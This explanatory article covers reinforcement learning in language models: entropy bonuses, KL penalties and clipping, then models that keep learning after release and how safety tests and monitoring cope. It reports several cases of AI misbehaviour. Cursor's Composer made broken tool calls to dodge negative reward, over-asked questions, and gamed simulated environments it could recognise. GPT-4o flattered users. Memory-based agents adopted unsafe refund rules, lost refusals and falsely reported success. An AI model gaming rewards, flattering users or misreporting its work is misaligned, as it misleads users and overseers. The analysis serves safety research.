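Jin's adaptive bonus is less sensitive because it depends on the model's current entropy. It works by negative feedback, applying only while entropy is below a target and gaining a little weight at each step until entropy recovers. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) compared a fixed bonus with another adaptive one. After about 175 steps, entropy had nearly run out in plain GRPO and was fluctuating wildly with the fixed bonus, and test scores stopped improving in both. With the adaptive bonus, entropy stayed stable and scores kept rising. *STARE*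 (2026) also steers entropy towards a target, by changing how much particular tokens count in each update. It kept training stable for thousands of steps in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Keeping entropy moderate isn't enough by itself. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, several methods did this and still scored much lower than the paper's own method, which also controls how entropy changes over time. Variety among bad proofs raises entropy just as variety among good ones does, so a model can meet an entropy target with variety that is useless or harmful.

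### Staying close to a reference model

A KL penalty discourages a model from moving away from a reference, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes

*J* = E[*r*] − β Σ π ln(π / π_ref)

Here E[*r*] is the average reward, π is the probability that the current model gives an answer, π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β is the strength of the penalty. The sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero when the two models match. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref × *e*^(*r*/β).

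In the algebra example, a β of 0.5 gives 70 percent algebra, 18 percent diagram and 12 percent wrong answers. A β of 0.1 gives 80 percent algebra and 20 percent diagram, with almost no wrong answers. Algebra stays exactly four times as likely as the diagram. The penalty stops one good answer from crowding out another, but it also preserves the reference's ratio between them. If the reference often does something harmful that the reward doesn't count against, the penalty won't remove that behavior.

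The penalty can also limit reward hacking, as long as the reward is bounded and the reference stays fixed. Suppose a cheating answer has a reference probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while every other answer earns 0. With β at 0.1, the cheating answer's probability rises to only about 2 percent. If it earned 2, its probability would rise above 99 percent. The same would happen with a reward of 1 if engineers made the trained model the new reference and trained again, because the second round would start from 2 percent. A system that keeps learning for months would therefore lose this protection if its reference were repeatedly updated to match the latest model.

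Cui and colleagues found that the penalty kept entropy stable but made the model less accurate. They got better results by penalizing only the tokens that contributed most to the loss of entropy, between 2 in 10,000 and 2 in 1,000. This version measures how far the model has changed from the one that just produced the answers, so it slows each update without holding the model near its original state. Average scores on seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6 to 40.6 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one. Penalizing so few tokens makes a difference because the model has little choice about most tokens in an answer.

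### Clipping and starting again

Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can change a token's probability. Under a common setting, once a rewarded token has become 20 percent more likely than when the model produced the batch, updates from that batch stop pushing it up. A token at 1 percent reaches the limit at 1.2 percent, and one at 50 percent reaches it at 60. A token at 90 percent can't reach its limit, which would be 108 percent. The cap therefore restrains increases in rare tokens but not in dominant ones.

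Raising the upper limit from 20 to 28 percent lets rare tokens gain more probability, and in Jin and colleagues' experiments it prevented entropy collapse. Loosening the lower limit made collapse worse, because unsuccessful rare tokens could then lose probability faster. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the higher upper limit raised scores at first, but training later became unstable and performance declined.

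Chen and colleagues found that clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens in their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, too few to provide a meaningful learning signal, although it still lowered entropy. Clipping is meant to prevent sudden large updates, a purpose unrelated to variety. It limits the pace of change but not the total, so a token whose probability rose by 20 percent in each of ten batches would end up about six times as likely.

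Engineers can also repair a model after it has narrowed. *Long-MDR* returns to the last version saved before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) instead trains the narrowed model toward a smoother spread of probabilities and then continues reinforcement learning. This produced a higher reward than uninterrupted training, while methods meant to preserve entropy from the start brought only small and inconsistent gains. Early stopping and rollback both depend on a score that reveals the problem. If a model earns more and more reward for a harmful behavior, both methods will keep the most harmful version because it has the best score.

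### Is there an entropy bonus in the brain?

Animals vary their choices even after long training, and they fall back on familiar actions when nothing favors a different action. In the experiments described so far, the variation resembles the effect of an entropy bonus, and the familiar actions resemble the reference policy in a KL penalty, but the experiments don't show that the underlying mechanisms are the same.

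Variation alone is weak evidence of a counterpart, because a learner with no entropy bonus also varies its choices until its policy becomes certain. A true counterpart would have to detect when behavior had become too uniform and make it more varied. Sensory-specific satiety makes a monkey switch foods, but it depends on how much of one food the monkey has eaten, not on how varied its choices are. Synaptic scaling brings a neuron's activity back towards a set level, much as Jin's bonus does for entropy, but it regulates firing rate rather than variety of behavior. To test for a counterpart, an experimenter could train animals until they almost always chose one of several equally rewarded actions, then keep the rewards the same and see whether variety returned.

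The action prediction error, a dopamine signal that Greenstreet and colleagues found in mice, comes closer to a KL penalty, since both grow when behavior departs from an established pattern. But the dopamine signal moves the habit towards the new behavior, while a KL penalty pulls the behavior back towards that of the reference model.

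## Products that learn from their users

A product that trains on its users' reactions changes while they are using it, so people may already depend on it when its range of behavior narrows. If this happens to a language model during a training run before release, engineers can discard the run.

### A new version every five hours

The company Cursor makes Tab, a code-completion tool, and Composer, a model that reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code on request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor keeps training Composer after release. Daily Dose of Data Science dates their account to March 2026.

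In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions between its editor's users and the current version of the model, and turns the users' responses into rewards. It uses these to adjust all of the model's weights, then checks the new version for significant regressions with a set of tests that includes its own CursorBench. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and collects data from its users for the next cycle. Each cycle takes about five hours.

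Cursor trains Composer on data from real users because a person is much harder to simulate than the computer it works on. Because the update cycle is short, nearly all of the data comes from the version being updated. According to Jackson and colleagues, older data would make an update more likely to strengthen a behavior past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With the new training, edits stayed in the users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error. Cursor turns reactions like the first two into rewards, so those results suggest that the training worked as intended but are weaker evidence that the code improved.

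### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and a call with a formatting mistake fails. At first, Cursor left replies with invalid calls out of the training data. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those replies never received a negative reward.

Broken calls became more common even though the model learned nothing from the dropped replies. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure −1, and the model solves 90 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones. A real attempt then averages +0.8 on an easy task and −0.6 on a hard one. Training therefore makes real attempts at hard tasks less likely, which makes other replies more likely. Broken calls gain some of that probability each time and never lose any, because the replies that contain them are dropped.

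This loop also raises the average score, which hides the damage. If 70 tasks in 100 are easy, the average starts at 0.38. Once every hard task ends in a broken call, only easy tasks remain in the data and the average rises to 0.8, although users get 63 solved tasks instead of 69. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scored −1 here, attempting a hard task would again be the better choice, since an attempt scores −0.6 on average.

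In the second loop, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and code it had not written could not lower that reward. Cursor wants Composer to ask some questions, because requests are often ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and editing fell sharply.

Jackson and colleagues do not explain the quirk, but a reward that only subtracts points for bad edits would cause it. Suppose a rejected edit loses 1 point and everything else scores 0. Suppose also that users reject half of the edits Composer makes for an ambiguous request, but only a tenth after it asks a question and gets an answer. The last column shows a reward with a turning point, where the first question has no penalty and the second subtracts 0.2 points.

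| Situation | Average score for an edit | Score for a question | Score for a question, with a turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After one answer | −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |

The turning point leads the model to ask one question and then edit. Otherwise, a question would always score better than an edit, and the model would keep asking. As with homeostatic rewards, the value of an action depends on how much of it has already happened. But this limit covers only questions, so the model might still learn to give long explanations instead of writing code. The limit also would not have reduced broken calls, which increased because of missing data.

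Cursor's staff caught the fall in editing through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the amount of editing. Jackson and colleagues do not say how long this took, or who noticed the broken calls. They argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users are less forgiving than a benchmark and each attempt becomes a bug report. Neither case supports this very well. Cursor had been discarding the examples in which users ran into broken calls, and Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring, not complaints, with catching the fall in editing.

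Simulated training is no less prone to reward hacking. Cursor reported unexpected cases in a later model, Composer 2.5, on programming tasks the company had generated for training.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

Users can also reward behavior they enjoy but that does them no good. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

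OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score it 0.3 lower. If ratings have a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer leads by 0.075. If they have half, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, even though the main signal has not changed. So two changes that each moved a quarter of the weight to ratings would look harmless separately, but together they would put the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes looked beneficial on its own.

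OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and launched the update anyway. The user trial was a poor check on the training because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a flattering answer could do well in both. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

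The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised to test for flattery and to block a launch over behavior problems even when user trials looked good.

GPT-4o's weights changed only when OpenAI released an update, so it was not learning continuously. But if the flattering version had stayed in use, the high ratings it received could have become training data for the next version, and the cycle could have repeated.

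### Promotion by outside tests

Meituan's food-delivery service Keeta also has a model that keeps learning from its work with customers, but does not train it on their ratings. Most customers never rate a conversation, and those who do may be reacting to a late courier, according to Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. (This is a different system from Lin's CARE.)

An outside AI model reviews the customer-service agent's conversations around the clock. When it confirms a failure and traces it to the agent rather than to a faulty tool or policy, the system finds the first wrong decision and writes a correction. The agent then generates a new reply at that point. A frozen copy of the agent, which also sees the diagnosis and the correction, computes probabilities for each token of the reply, and training moves the agent's probabilities towards them. The agent therefore learns from its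 own output without judging it.

Before a new version can replace the current one, it has to handle 559 fixed cases with simulated customers. Its score is the average of the percentage of cases it passes and the percentage in which reviewers confirm no failure, and it must at least match the current version's. The new version then serves real customers alongside GPT-5.4, the model Meituan wanted to replace, and a person has to approve its promotion.

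The table shows the agent over five rounds. V0 had learned only from old conversations. The last column gives the difference in customer satisfaction between the agent and GPT-5.4 over the same period, in percentage points.

| Version | Cases passed | Confirmed failures | Combined score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.4% | 93.3 | −4.6 |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | 94.4 | −8.0 |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 94.9 | −4.9 |
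| V3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | 95.4 | −3.1 |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | 95.5 | +0.3 |
| V5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | 96.1 | +1.7 |

The agent did not collapse, and its final satisfaction ratings were about the same as GPT-5.4's. The small leads of the last two versions could be due to chance. But in the first round, the test score rose while the satisfaction gap widened. That may also be due to chance, because few customers left ratings, but Jiang and colleagues have not yet checked how closely their simulated customers resemble real ones. Engineers also changed the software around the model between versions, so the training may not account for all of the improvement in test scores.

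One experiment shows why the score has two parts. Jiang and colleagues used a different method to train a variant of V4 on the same few hundred corrections, and the variant began handing conversations to a human in its first reply. Because it did so little, reviewers confirmed failures in only 1.9 percent of its cases, fewer than for V5, and it would have ranked first on a test that counted only failures. But it passed only 15.1 percent of the cases, and its combined score was 56.6. Nobody had rewarded it for handing customers over, so this was a training failure rather than a loop like Composer's.

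### Errors that survive in memory

An agent with frozen weights can still learn through its stored memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that saved its past conversations and their ratings. They ran it for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60, then dropped sharply. Shortly before the drop, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then adopted the rule that refunds bring high ratings.

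Because a single simulated history can't show how often this happens, Shao and colleagues also gave seven language models 40 handwritten histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. The models acted unsafely in 71.8 percent of cases with these histories and in none without them. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the rate to 51.4 percent.

Deleting an agent's bad rule may not get rid of it for good. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out that a rule affects what the agent does, and the agent saves a record of what it did. When it later looks through its records for lessons, it may derive the same bad rule again. Wang and colleagues found links between earlier and later rules that are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents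 also copy the records they retrieve, so one mistaken record can spoil later tasks even without a rule.

Wang and colleagues designed an agent that keeps its records but writes new guidance for each task and discards that guidance afterwards. They tested it with three language models on three sets of tasks, and it had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations. Some other designs did worse than an agent with no memory. With Llama 4 Scout, for example, an agent that stored general lessons completed 7 percent of simulated household tasks, compared with 29 percent for an agent without memory.

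*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tested deletion directly, using cases where an agent had retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. With the lesson in place, the agent made the expected error in 50 percent of 60 runs. Deleting the lesson reduced that to 30 percent and raised the share of successful runs from 40 to 55 percent. Correcting the lesson worked better than deleting it. The model might have made some of the remaining errors anyway.

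A memory that was correct when the agent saved it can also become wrong. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had six models use simple tools, such as a task list, and then changed a tool without telling them. For example, they reversed a priority scale so that 4 meant most urgent instead of 1. When the documentation gave only the range of a scale like this, agents succeeded 63 percent of the time with no experience, 100 percent with current experience, and 23 percent with outdated experience.

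Experienced agents looked up the documentation before acting in at most 6 percent of runs, and they often used a field's old name even when the tool definition they were given listed the new one. The tools accepted outdated requests without signaling an error, and the agents nearly always reported success. Having agents check the result afterwards worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

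*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes an agent designed to keep confident mistakes out of its memory. The agent could write notes only after learning whether it had succeeded, and after a failure it could record what to avoid but not a guess at the right answer. On simulated banking requests, the model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often with this memory as without it, and 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct solution after each failure.

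Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. The feedback they used was unusually good because a program checked the bank's records after each conversation. Waiting for feedback would not have helped Shao's agent, because the misleading lesson came from the feedback.

### Do earlier safety tests still apply?

A safety test before release is useful because people will use the same model that passed it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant to explain how learning after release could undermine such tests. The assistant refuses to write malware during testing. After release, some users object to its refusals, most of them with legitimate reasons. If updates reward whatever satisfies users, the assistant learns to give in more often. User satisfaction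 can't correct this, because a criminal who gets working malware is also satisfied.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that an agent's goals could change as well. Developers can choose training tasks that don't reward bad conduct, but after release the agent learns from its job, and some jobs do reward it. People who bill by the hour, for instance, can become less honest about their time. An agent might also notice that two of its goals conflict, decide which matters more and store the conclusion. If many copies of the agent share a memory, the conclusion would reach all of them.

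A new belief could change what an agent does even if its goal stays the same. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* imagines an agent that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest to people, and that later concludes that some AI systems count as people.

The evidence for changes in behavior is stronger than the evidence for changes in goals, which consists mainly of analogies with people and anecdotes about chatbots. After Shao and colleagues let a coding agent store strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent. They also found that models became gradually less safe when they trained on tasks they had generated themselves, even though the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In one such model, extra safety training afterwards restored only part of the lost safety. These results don't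 show whether the systems' goals changed, but safety results from before the learning no longer described how the systems behaved.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also says the risks it raises are much smaller if people can read what an agent has learned and if the agent can't move arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined. Developers could filter stored notes, repeat the tests, and add a little training in good conduct before each release. Learning after release could even improve safety, because developers could correct a failure soon after it appeared.

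A reviewer could probably spot a note that refunds bring high ratings. Reading the notes helps less in Xu's experiment, because an outdated memory looks like a current one until someone compares it with the tool. Changes to weights are even harder to inspect, and there is no sure way to remove one harmful lesson from them.

A limit on how far a model can change needs a fixed reference, just as a KL penalty does. Suppose a model refuses 1 percent fewer harmful requests with each update. If each version only has to be close to the one before, every update may pass, but with an update every five hours, refusals would fall by 28 percent in a week and 76 percent in a month. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore suggests measuring the distance from the version that testers evaluated, and testing again whenever that distance grows too large. It acknowledges that nobody has fully developed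 such limits yet.

Tight limits could also make an agent less useful. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models could ever invent whole new fields by themselves but thinks they would at least have to keep changing their weights to do so. Companies that want such abilities would have a reason to loosen the limits.

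Repeated testing has its own problems. Testers would find it hard to recreate months of accumulated memories, and a model that learns from its tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that Cursor's model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and will try tricks in the simulation to get a better reward. Testing in simulation every five hours may therefore miss how the model treats its users.

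### How long can people keep up?

People who monitor a product can catch problems that nobody foresaw, whereas a limit inside the learner covers only what its designer thought of. Cursor was tracking edits, so it didn't need a preset limit on questions to notice that editing was falling. But people have to monitor the right measure and act on what they find. OpenAI had no measure of flattery and overruled the testers who sensed a problem.

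More frequent updates leave less time to notice a problem before the next release. OpenAI took about two days after the rollout to conclude that its update had gone wrong. Cursor could release nine versions in that time.

Monitoring also requires enough data. An 80 percent chance of detecting that approval has fallen from 80 to 78 percent between two versions requires about 6,500 ratings of each. At 1,300 ratings an hour, collecting 6,500 takes five hours, or one update cycle. If tasks become ten times as long and ratings a tenth as frequent, it takes 50 hours, or ten cycles.

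Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before they return to the user. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes plans to train on longer problems. With longer tasks, feedback would be rarer but more informative, because users would be judging a finished piece of work.

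If feedback takes more than five hours to arrive, it will often be about a version that Cursor has already replaced. Cursor would have to either train on older data, which risks making the model overdo a behavior, or update less often. Slower updates would also give people more time to notice problems. Meituan's six versions were in service over 11 weeks.

Software can do some of the monitoring. For example, a company could halt updates automatically whenever the share of replies with edits leaves a set range. This check would respond as quickly as the system learns, but like a limit in the reward, it would protect only the quantities that someone had chosen to track. It would also leave the faulty version in use until someone restored an earlier one.

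That delay matters little if the fault is asking a needless question. It matters more when an agent works alone for eight hours, because the agent could delete files or send messages long before its user looks at the result. Monitoring results can improve the next version, but only a limit built into the agent or an automatic check on each action can prevent harm during the task.
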